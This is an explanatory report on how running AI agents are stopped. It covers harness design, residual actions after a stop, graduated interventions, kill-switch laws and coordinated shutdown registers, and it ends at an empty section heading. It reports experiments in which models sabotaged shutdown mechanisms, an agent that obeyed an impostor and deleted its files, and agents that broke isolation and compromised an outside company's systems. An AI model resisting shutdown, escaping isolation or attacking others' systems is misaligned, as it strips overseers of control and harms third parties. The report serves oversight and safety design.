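# Stopping a running AI system: interruption latency, containment and the state of unfinished work

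## What it takes to stop a running AI system

An AI agent is harder to stop than a chatbot because it does more than produce text. It runs commands, changes files, sends payments and starts other programs, some of which keep running after the agent stops. Stopping an agent means both ending the computation that selects its next action and dealing with the actions already under way.

In public debate, people usually call the means of stopping a running AI system a "kill switch", a term from machinery, and the European Union's AI Act uses the term "stop" button. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked several researchers about the idea in September 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration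 than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, thought that stopping a system locally was technically trivial, since whoever controls the servers can unplug a cable. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred the phrase "an ecosystem of actions". These answers conflict less than they seem to, because unplugging the cable stops the servers but may not stop everything they have started, depending on how the agent is built.

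### The parts of a running agent

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database and refund every order the old system charged twice.

The agent's core is a model, a large file of learned numbers used to turn text into more text. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it happens on inference servers, which often belong to the model's developer or a cloud company. These servers may handle requests from many customers at once, so switching them off to stop the shop's agent could stop other people's agents too.

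The harness is the software that passes information to the model, runs the tools it asks for and keeps the task going. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results and repeats. A tool call is a request by the model for the harness to do something, such as run a command or send a payment. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes, the cycle ends when a reply contains no tool calls or after a set number of rounds. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) also lists maintaining state and resuming work among a harness's functions. A harness that can resume a job after a break may also resume one that somebody meant to end.

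The tools come next. Some run inside the harness, and others run as child processes, which are separate programs that the harness launches and that may launch programs of their own. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of a web development server that starts further processes to watch files for changes. To end such a command, the paper's harness signals the whole group of processes, since a signal to the first process alone could miss the others. It then waits five seconds for them to shut down in an orderly way and kills any that remain.

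The agent needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to an account or service, to do anything outside its own machine. The shop's agent holds one for the database and one for the payment company. The payment company runs on computers that the shop doesn't control, so once it has accepted a refund, switching off the agent doesn't reverse it. Finally, the agent may have started other agents, such as one for each country's orders, each with its own cycle and perhaps its own credentials.

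Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, groups these parts into four layers: model, harness, tools and environment. It warns that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Similarly, a model may stop working on request while a background command, or a helper agent on another machine, keeps running.

### A command that outlived its stop

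Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and tested what happened when a user pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program in a terminal, during a 30-second command. The harness immediately returned the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and made its intended change. The harness process waited for the command and exited after about 30 seconds with code 0, which conventionally signals success. This happened in all three runs.

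On screen, the stop appeared to work at once. It did keep new work from starting, since in Joshi's other tests no new tool started and no new request went to the model after the harness accepted a stop. But work in progress survived. This term covers everything begun but not finished when the stop arrives, including tool calls, delegated tasks, scheduled jobs and partial changes. The change the command went on to make was a residual action, which is an action that takes effect after the stop order.

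An operator can confirm that the model has stopped answering by checking inference alone. Confirming that nothing more will happen requires checking that every part of the system is quiescent, meaning that nothing the system started is still running or able to start. A system with a refund still scheduled for midnight is not quiescent at six in the evening, even if nothing is running then.

The false result can also do damage later. If the shop's agent resumes with a record that a refund command never finished, it will probably run the command again, and the customer will get the money twice.

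Three runs in one operating mode of one harness, tested by its own builder, can't show how common the fault is. They do show that one of the two claims can be true while the other is false, on an ordinary computer and with no resistance from the model. The method of stopping also mattered. When Crewroom's central process died, the command stopped too, again in three runs out of three. This isn't a general remedy, because Joshi saw commands keep running after a crash in other harnesses.

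### Degrees of intervention

An operator who sees something odd usually has options between doing nothing and switching everything off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill before Congress, lists measures to match the severity and immediacy of a risk. They range from throttling, through restricting a capability and suspending the system, to shutting it down. The bill doesn't define these terms, so the definitions below are working ones, adapted to the parts of an agent. They also cover isolation, which isn't on the bill's list.

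**Throttling** slows a system or shrinks it. The bill lists three things to throttle: the rate of inference, users' access and the allocation of computing power. The shop's agent might keep issuing refunds, but at ten an hour instead of a thousand, which gives a person time to look at them.

**Pausing** stops the harness from sending more requests to the model or starting more tools, but the harness keeps what it needs to resume. The agent still has its credentials, and commands already running will finish unless the pause also covers them.

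**Isolating** cuts the system off from what it could affect. The operator closes its network connection, revokes its credentials or blocks its route to a particular service. The agent may keep running and producing tool calls, but the payment company now rejects them. To undo this, someone has to issue new credentials and reopen the connections.

**Shutting down** ends the processes running the harness, the tools and any helper agents. It also ends the inference behind them if the operator controls it. Anything the harness has not saved is lost.

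The measures are ordered roughly by how much the operator takes away and how much effort it takes to restore. The order isn't strict, because a paused agent computes nothing but can still reach the payment company when it resumes, while an isolated agent can keep computing but can't reach anything. A severe measure can also be incomplete. If the shop shuts down the main harness but leaves the credentials valid and the helper agents running elsewhere, it has stopped less than isolation would have.

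### Interruptibility, containment and compliance

Interruptibility is the ability of authorised people to pause, redirect or stop a running AI system, whether or not the system cooperates. Containment limits what a system can reach or affect, whether or not it is running. An agent in a sealed test environment may be well contained but have no working stop control. A shop's agent may stop as soon as anyone asks, but have already sent a thousand wrong refunds because nothing limited what it could send.

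Compliance means that the model itself stops making tool calls once it receives an order to halt. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured this by giving an agent the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory and load, then delivering a halt notice after its first or second command. In one version, the notice appeared in the output of the agent's own command. The study recorded whether the agent issued any further commands, how many, and whether its final message mentioned the halt. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI models from 2024, so its results would be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

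*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews experiments in which some AI models resisted being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages, made most models more likely to resist. These situations were artificial, and the models Perez names date from 2025. A benchmark with more realistic, harmless scenarios found a shutdown resistance rate of about 16%, among the lowest for the misbehaviours it covered. Perez concludes that the experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

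Agents can also comply too readily. Perez cites a case from a study of deployed agents in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The definition of interruptibility specifies authorised people to exclude cases like this, where someone with no right to stop the agent gains the power to do so.

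An operator can interrupt an AI system without its compliance because the model's output is separate from the action it requests. As Perez points out, a model that "sends" an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account has to send it. An operator can revoke that program's credential or cut its connection whatever the model produces. This works only while the controls are beyond the agent's reach. An agent with permission to create new credentials, for example, could replace a revoked one.

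Containment is set up before an agent runs and limits the damage if the agent is stopped late, but it doesn't block network routes that the rules allow. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic places fixed limits on an agent's files, network access and execution environment because it doesn't want to rely only on permission prompts or the model's training. The company also reported failures along network routes that its own rules permitted, and it revised the designs afterwards.

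### Speed, reliability and the state of the work

Judging a stop comes down to how fast it is, how reliably it works and what condition it leaves the work in.

Interruption latency measures how quickly a system stops. Here it means the time from a stop order to the last effect the system produces. In Joshi's Ctrl-C test it was up to about 30 seconds, although the screen suggested the stop was almost immediate. A reliable stop must also work while a person is approving an action, during a network failure, or against a model that resists. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and no cause was found. The stop should also leave the work in a safe state, meaning that people can leave the halted system and whatever depends on it without further harm. A customer database with half its records moved may not be in a safe state.

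Stopping an agent quickly can conflict with leaving its work in a consistent state. An immediate stop keeps latency short but may leave the database partly updated. A graceful stop lets the agent finish or undo its current step first, but the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

Longer tasks make the conflict worse, because more work is in progress when the order to stop comes and someone is less likely to be watching. Joshi's harness allows about 100 steps in a single turn of work. Each step is one request to the model plus the tool runs that follow. If the model's provider stops responding, the harness gives up after about ten minutes when a person is present, but keeps trying for an hour or more when nobody is. Agents have also gained more access. Anthropic has written that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal company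 service, and that such access is now routine.

Agents are harder to stop reliably when there are many of them. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test in July 2026 found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A stop order that reaches 99% of 1,200 agents leaves 12 running, and any of those may be able to start more.

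Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Many of those cases involved deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, where people had some practical means of intervening but mostly lacked clear authority to use it. In cases involving an agent, they mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop it.

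## What laws and standards require

A few governments have passed laws that create a duty or a power to stop AI systems, and American lawmakers have proposed several more. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy texts up to early October 2026, including statutes, technical standards and AI companies' safety policies. Most came from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only three of those apply to an AI system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four apply to a service, a flow of content or a licence, so the underlying AI system can keep running.

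Perez found none of the seven binding texts complete. They don't specify how the companies that control different parts of a system should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The shortest fixed deadline for carrying out a stop is 96 hours, in California's AI Transparency Act. A company has that long to revoke a customer's licence after discovering that the customer has modified a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. Most of the other provisions use words such as "promptly" or give no time at all.

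The table compares the EU and Korean provisions with three American texts, none of which obliges an AI company to build a stop today.

| Instrument | Who must act | What they must be able to stop | How fast | What they must preserve | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Providers of high-risk systems | The system, bringing it to a safe state | No time given | Nothing tied to the stop | Regulators can check the design documents | Enacted, but deferred to December 2027 and August 2028 |
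| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Developers, providers and users who receive a request | The technology and the services it provides | No time given | Nothing tied to the stop | Nobody named | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Large commercial AI companies | Inference, user access, chosen accounts or use patterns, the whole system | No deadline for the stop; confirmation "as soon as practicable" | Model weights and telemetry | Department of Homeland Security, after an order | In a House committee in late November |
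| California executive order of 18 September 2026 | State officials and their advisers | Frontier models, if a law follows | Not yet proposed | Not yet proposed | An independent organisation, if a law follows | Signed; advice due by 16 November |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the costliest models, and some computing-cluster operators | Training, the model and derivatives under the developer's control | "Promptly" | Nothing tied to the stop | Outside auditors | Vetoed in September 2024 |

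### The European stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The company that supplies such a system (the provider) must build it so that people at the organisation using it (the deployer) can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching one. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require a stop button for it.

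The deployer's own overseers are responsible for using the stop button, and no public authority can press it. The deployer must separately suspend a system when it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk. Perez notes that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find the risk.

Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

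Legal responsibility can also move away from the company that controls the system. If a bank puts its own name on a high-risk system bought from a developer, the bank becomes the legal provider. The developer may still run the model on its own servers, but the developer now owes the bank only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez observes that these duties under the Act are meant for certifying the system rather than stopping it.

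None of this obliges a provider to supply a stop button yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### Powers already in force in Asia

Since 2020, Article 60 has allowed the head of any central government agency in Korea to ask a developer, provider or user of "intelligent information technology" to activate an emergency shutdown when this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The European stop-button requirement gives officials no such power.

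The duty to build a shutdown function is much weaker. The Minister of Science and ICT may publish what the function should involve and may recommend that companies adopt it. A company that never adopted it could receive a request it cannot carry out, and Article 60 doesn't settle whether that counts as good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because every central agency holds it and no dedicated body supports it. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

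Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall. These powers apply only after a serious incident has occurred, except for older systems during a transition period.

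China comes closest to having a binding rule on preserving evidence. Its 2026 measures on human-like AI services require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. The rule covers one kind of consumer product and applies only if the provider itself discovers the threat.

### From "full shutdown" to the AI Kill Switch Act

California's legislature passed an earlier American bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant ending the model's training, its operation and the operation of every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September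 2024. His veto message argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

The federal bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives records as introduced on 23 July 2026, takes up the idea but leaves out training. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring large AI companies to maintain four technical capabilities:

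- stopping inference
- ending user access
- suspending access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shutting the technology down.

The bill doesn't explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference, and the difference may matter a great deal for an agent. If a model developer stopped answering the shop's requests, it would have successfully used one of its four capabilities, but refunds already under way could still go out.

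Throttling isn't among the four, but it is on the bill's list of graduated measures, which also includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires the Secretary only to consider that list when writing the rules. But the sponsors' own description, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), presents the ability to throttle as a requirement. The bill also calls for voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but gives the department 180 days to publish them, so companies could face the rule before they see the standards.

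After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary would decide whether a "covered incident" has taken place and, if so, could issue an emergency order for a proportionate response. The company would then have to preserve the system's model weights (its learned numbers) and telemetry (the data it sends back about its own operation), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

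The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies to preserving, notifying and confirming. The bill sets no separate deadline for the stop itself, although a company can't honestly confirm a stop it hasn't made. The bill also doesn't define when a stop is complete, so a company might send its confirmation when its servers stop producing output, while residual actions continue elsewhere.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in effect meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't cover how an order ends or what a company must demonstrate before restarting the system.

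Penalties reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Minor violations and technical defects are exempt if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. On its face, this exception would excuse a company with a broken stop control if it repaired the control in time. The Secretary could investigate before any incident, but the bill requires an audit only after an order, when a faulty control may already have caused harm.

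Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Which systems and incidents the bill would reach

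The bill applies to a company only if it operates a covered technology or a system that incorporates one, makes "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill would therefore not cover a developer that uses its model only for its own research and sells nothing, however powerful the model.

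It is less clear whether the bill covers the internal models of a company that also sells AI. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. Yet the capability rule refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology does not require release. On this wider reading, a large developer covered because of its public products must also be able to stop its internal models. If the narrower reading meant that each model had to pass the revenue test on its own, a new model would, oddly, stay outside the bill at least until the calendar year after its release, because it would have no earlier earnings.

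Testing raises a separate problem. The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

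All four must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.

The Hugging Face attack began in such a test. OpenAI said it "occurred during an internal evaluation", and it involved an unreleased model, according to Roll Call's reporting, cited by Broadband Breakfast. The government could still argue that the exclusion for red-teaming doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The sponsors lead their case for the bill with this attack, so it would make sense for them to settle the question in its text.

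The exclusion affects incident reports and emergency orders, but it wouldn't release a company from the duty to maintain the four capabilities. Even with a clear power to intervene, the government couldn't have ordered OpenAI to halt this attack in time. According to Perez, Hugging Face ended the break-in without learning who was behind it, and OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents were responsible until four days later.

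The bill doesn't cover the sponsors' other example well either. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, citing a method for bypassing the models' safeguards. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill addresses the problems this episode caused. But a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard isn't a covered incident by itself, so the Secretary would have had to wait until a listed incident occurred.

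The Secretary could fix some of this by regulation. The Secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and could use those updates to include internal models. That duty doesn't extend to the definition of "covered incident", so Congress itself would probably have to decide how the law treats testing.

### California's second attempt

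Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed an executive order on AI safety. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It doesn't itself require companies to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to California law. Newsom announced the experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Any recommendation that companies build in a way to stop their systems would need a new law to become binding.

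The proposal differs from the federal bill in who checks the stop and when. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the questions for the experts, including how to create a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, with an independent organisation regularly verifying that it works. These checks could reveal a broken control before an emergency. The order also speeds up two new laws, one on independent assessment of AI systems and one on a register of AI auditors, which could supply the people to do the checking.

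A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. They must disclose an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not give anyone the power to interrupt the model in the meantime. The experts are also to consider widening the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control cases like the Hugging Face attack.

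Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed a revision on 19 November that would keep state laws that protect people more. Under the original wording, California might be able to require a switch but have trouble requiring outside verification of it.

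### Voluntary standards and company policies

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing risk, along with others such as least privilege, auditability and human oversight. They warn that the practices and evidence behind the principles vary widely in maturity, and that no single actor can make agents safe. The report is not binding. It lists interruptibility separately from human oversight, whereas the AI Act treats the stop button as part of oversight.

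Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, including how long each would take to reach every endpoint where the system runs. This is close to a measure of interruption latency, although the system's effects may continue after the change has reached every endpoint. Perez points out that the standard assumes these abilities exist without requiring anyone to build them. The risk management framework from NIST, the U.S. standards agency, recommends mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems, but neither it nor Microsoft's standard has legal force.

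The leading developers' safety policies deal mainly with decisions to train or release a model. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment "as needed" in some competitive situations. Google DeepMind's policy is to withhold deployment if a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that level for its Astra model, it continued development but paused the internal uses that didn't meet its stricter security controls and contained the model in isolated test environments.

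On 29 September, six American companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord recommends four layers of controls and audits but does not provide for halting a system.

### A rule with a number in seconds

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more exact. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 binds investment firms whose software places orders on trading venues such as stock exchanges. Article 12 requires each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it connects to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. Article 16 requires it to monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

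Under these rules, a stop must cancel unexecuted orders but leaves completed trades in place. Each unexecuted order is at a known venue under the firm's name, and the venue has a procedure for cancelling it. An AI agent's pending work is more varied and may include a running command, a refund waiting at a payment company and a task for another agent. A law on agents could still require operators to know which agent started each pending action and to be able to cancel actions held by other services.

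The five-second limit covers only the alert. A person may still need to decide what to do, and Article 12 requires immediate cancellation without specifying a time. The law sets no numerical limit for the whole period from the first sign of trouble to the last effect. But it does give supervisors one interval they can measure, which the AI laws in Perez's survey don't provide for a running system.

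### The argument over a mandate

Lieu and Moran argue that no current law requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain a working ability to intervene when those systems behave dangerously. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down an AI model that goes out of control. Moran presents the bill as a matter of stewardship, arguing that AI should keep advancing and people should remain able to control it. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says he expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to ship faster and win customers in riskier markets. The statement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, which is strong support for the principle but not evidence that this bill would achieve it.

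The best argument for the mandate is that technical controls have to be built before an incident, because an emergency order can't create them after it has begun. In the agent cases in Perez's incident data where a stop was possible but nobody had the means to carry it out, the missing element was usually technical rather than legal. A company may prefer not to pay for these controls if its competitors don't.

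The main worry on the other side is disruption. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the question of continuity for businesses that depend on a model the government might shut down. The June directive concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

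Anthropic contested that order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Its position lends some support to a law with clear triggers and a right of review, though it isn't an endorsement of this particular bill.

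The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Its June 2026 executive order on AI states that the section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Critics of stricter controls warn that slowing American development could make the country less competitive, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). This objection applies more strongly to a pause on development than to a duty to maintain a stop control, which barely slows development until someone uses it.

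Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The House version would forbid training or modifying covered advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The department could also order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Both versions went to committee. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in kill switches in both parties, but predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

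Perez supports a mandate but thinks a single switch is the wrong model for it. He would require whoever controls each point where an agent can be halted to maintain a way to stop it there, and would give public authorities emergency power over the underlying infrastructure. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. He also warns that each additional person authorized to stop a system is someone else an impostor could pose as, so the system has to verify both who sent an order and whether that person may give it.

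More precise controls would partly address the objection about disruption. If Anthropic had been able to separate the users covered by the June order from everyone else, it could have complied without withdrawing the models worldwide. The bill's third capability, suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use, is a control of this kind. It would work only if the company could identify the right accounts quickly, and the bill sets no standard for doing so.

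## Where a system can be stopped and what keeps running

Perez wants a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent. He distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or tools. He also includes controls built into the computing hardware. The table applies this approach to the shop's agent at seven points, a provisional list based on the parts of an agent and the services around it.

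| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What the stop achieves | What it leaves running | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The organisation using the agent | No new requests to the model, no new tool calls | Background programs, scheduled jobs, helper agents | Other software restarts the harness, which resumes the job |
| Host machine | The organisation, or the cloud company it rents from | Ends every program on that machine | Work on other machines and at outside services | Automatic recovery starts a replacement machine |
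| Model's servers | The model's developer or a cloud company | The agent gets no further output from the model | Commands under way, schedules, background programs | The harness switches to another model, or copies run elsewhere |
| Network access | The organisation, cloud companies, internet providers | Nothing crosses the boundary | Everything inside the boundary, and effects already outside it | Someone overlooks a route, or the rules permit it |
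| Credentials | Whoever issues them | Services refuse new requests | The agent's own computation, open sessions, requests already accepted | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Outside services | The companies that run them | The service rejects or cancels the agent's requests | The agent, and its work everywhere else | The action is already complete, or nobody can be reached |
| Electrical power | Data-centre operators, utilities, grid operators | Ends all computing in the building | Copies and jobs in other buildings | Backup power takes over |

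The shop fully controls only the harness. For most of the other points, it depends on a cloud company, the model's developer or the payment company, and it is better to work out whom to call before an incident than during one. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, has told organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

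### The harness and the host machine

Stopping the harness is usually the most precise option. The shop can end one agent without disturbing the others, and the harness can save what it needs to continue later. But the harness can only end work that it tracks and still controls. In Joshi's Ctrl-C test, the harness reported a command as aborted while the command kept running.

A harness may also restart after an operator stops it. Many organisations run supervisor software that restarts any program that crashes, and a supervisor may treat an operator's stop as a crash. If the harness saved its progress, it then resumes the refunds where it left off. To prevent this, the operator has to turn off the automatic restart before stopping the harness, or use a stop command that the supervisor recognises.

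Switching off the host machine ends every program on it, including background commands the harness has lost track of and programs unrelated to the agent. If the shop's website runs on the same computer as the agent, stopping the refunds this way also takes the website offline, so staff may hesitate to do it. The restart problem also arises in cloud systems, many of which automatically replace a failed machine with a new one built from the same template.

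### Work that outlives the agent

Neither kind of stop halts work that another machine or service is running. Three kinds of work commonly continue after the agent that started them has stopped, each for a different reason.

A background program is a separate process that the operating system normally keeps running after the program that launched it has ended. It therefore keeps running after a stop at the harness, unless the machine itself is lost. A scheduled job is an entry in a timer service, which starts the job at the set time without checking whether the agent that scheduled it still exists. A delegated task belongs to another agent, whose own cycle continues until the task ends. The shop could shut down its main agent at six in the evening while a background program keeps copying customer records, the helper for German orders keeps issuing refunds, and another batch is still scheduled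 for midnight.

Saved information can also lead to further activity after a job is stopped. An agent may have written instructions into a memory that other agents read, or changed a program's configuration. Another agent could act on those instructions the next day, even though nothing from the original job ran overnight.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) proposes coordinated shutdown to deal with such leftovers. Lu, of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, designed it for environments in which people test AI systems, though the same problem arises in ordinary use. The environment records the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and their permissions. When a stop order is given, a shutdown controller looks up the related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It also covers agents that were only helping with the test,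 and it disables saved instructions or configuration changes that could restart the work. An independent program then checks for anything left over.

For the controller to act on an entry in such a register, the entry has to contain more than the task's name. A practical minimum would be:

- an identifier for the task, and one for the agent or task that started it
- where the task runs and how to cancel it there
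- which credentials it uses
- when, or on what event, it can start
- whether it is waiting, running, finished or cancelled.

The entry for the midnight refunds would show that the German helper created them, that they are in the payment company's queue, and which request cancels them. Because work branches, the controller needs each entry's link to its parent to trace the work from the main agent to a helper, and from the helper to a job that the main agent has no record of.

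The software also has to record a task in the register before starting it. If it launches a program first, a crash before it makes the entry leaves the program running with no record. Recording first can leave an entry for a task that never started, but the only consequence is that the controller issues an unnecessary cancellation.

The agent shouldn't keep the register itself. Lu requires that agents be unable to modify either the records or the shutdown controls. Even an honest agent would leave gaps in the register, because a command it runs may launch other programs that don't appear in the command's output. The operating system can help by grouping a command with its descendants, but a program can sometimes leave a simple group. A container mostly solves this problem. It encloses a set of programs that the operating system can end as a whole, including any that the harness never detected.

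A stop can fail if its steps happen in the wrong order. Lu gives the example of a program set to start a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers use such arrangements, for instance, to start a backup when a main system fails. If the operator ends the agent first, the missing signal starts the task, so the controller has to disable the task before the agent is ended. If a service must stay up, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

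New work can also appear during the shutdown. Suppose the controller reads the register, finds three helpers and starts cancelling them, but one launches a fourth just before it ends. The controller would miss the fourth unless it had already blocked new starts or kept rereading the register until it found no new helpers. Blocking new starts is simpler and should be the first step in the procedure.

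Lu acknowledges that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks. If the operator stops less to avoid this, an incomplete register could cause them to miss some of the affected work. The article reports no trials of its design, so how complete such a register would be in practice is unknown. Many scheduling services and outside companies also have no reason to report to a customer's register, and some offer no way to cancel a task.

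### The model's servers

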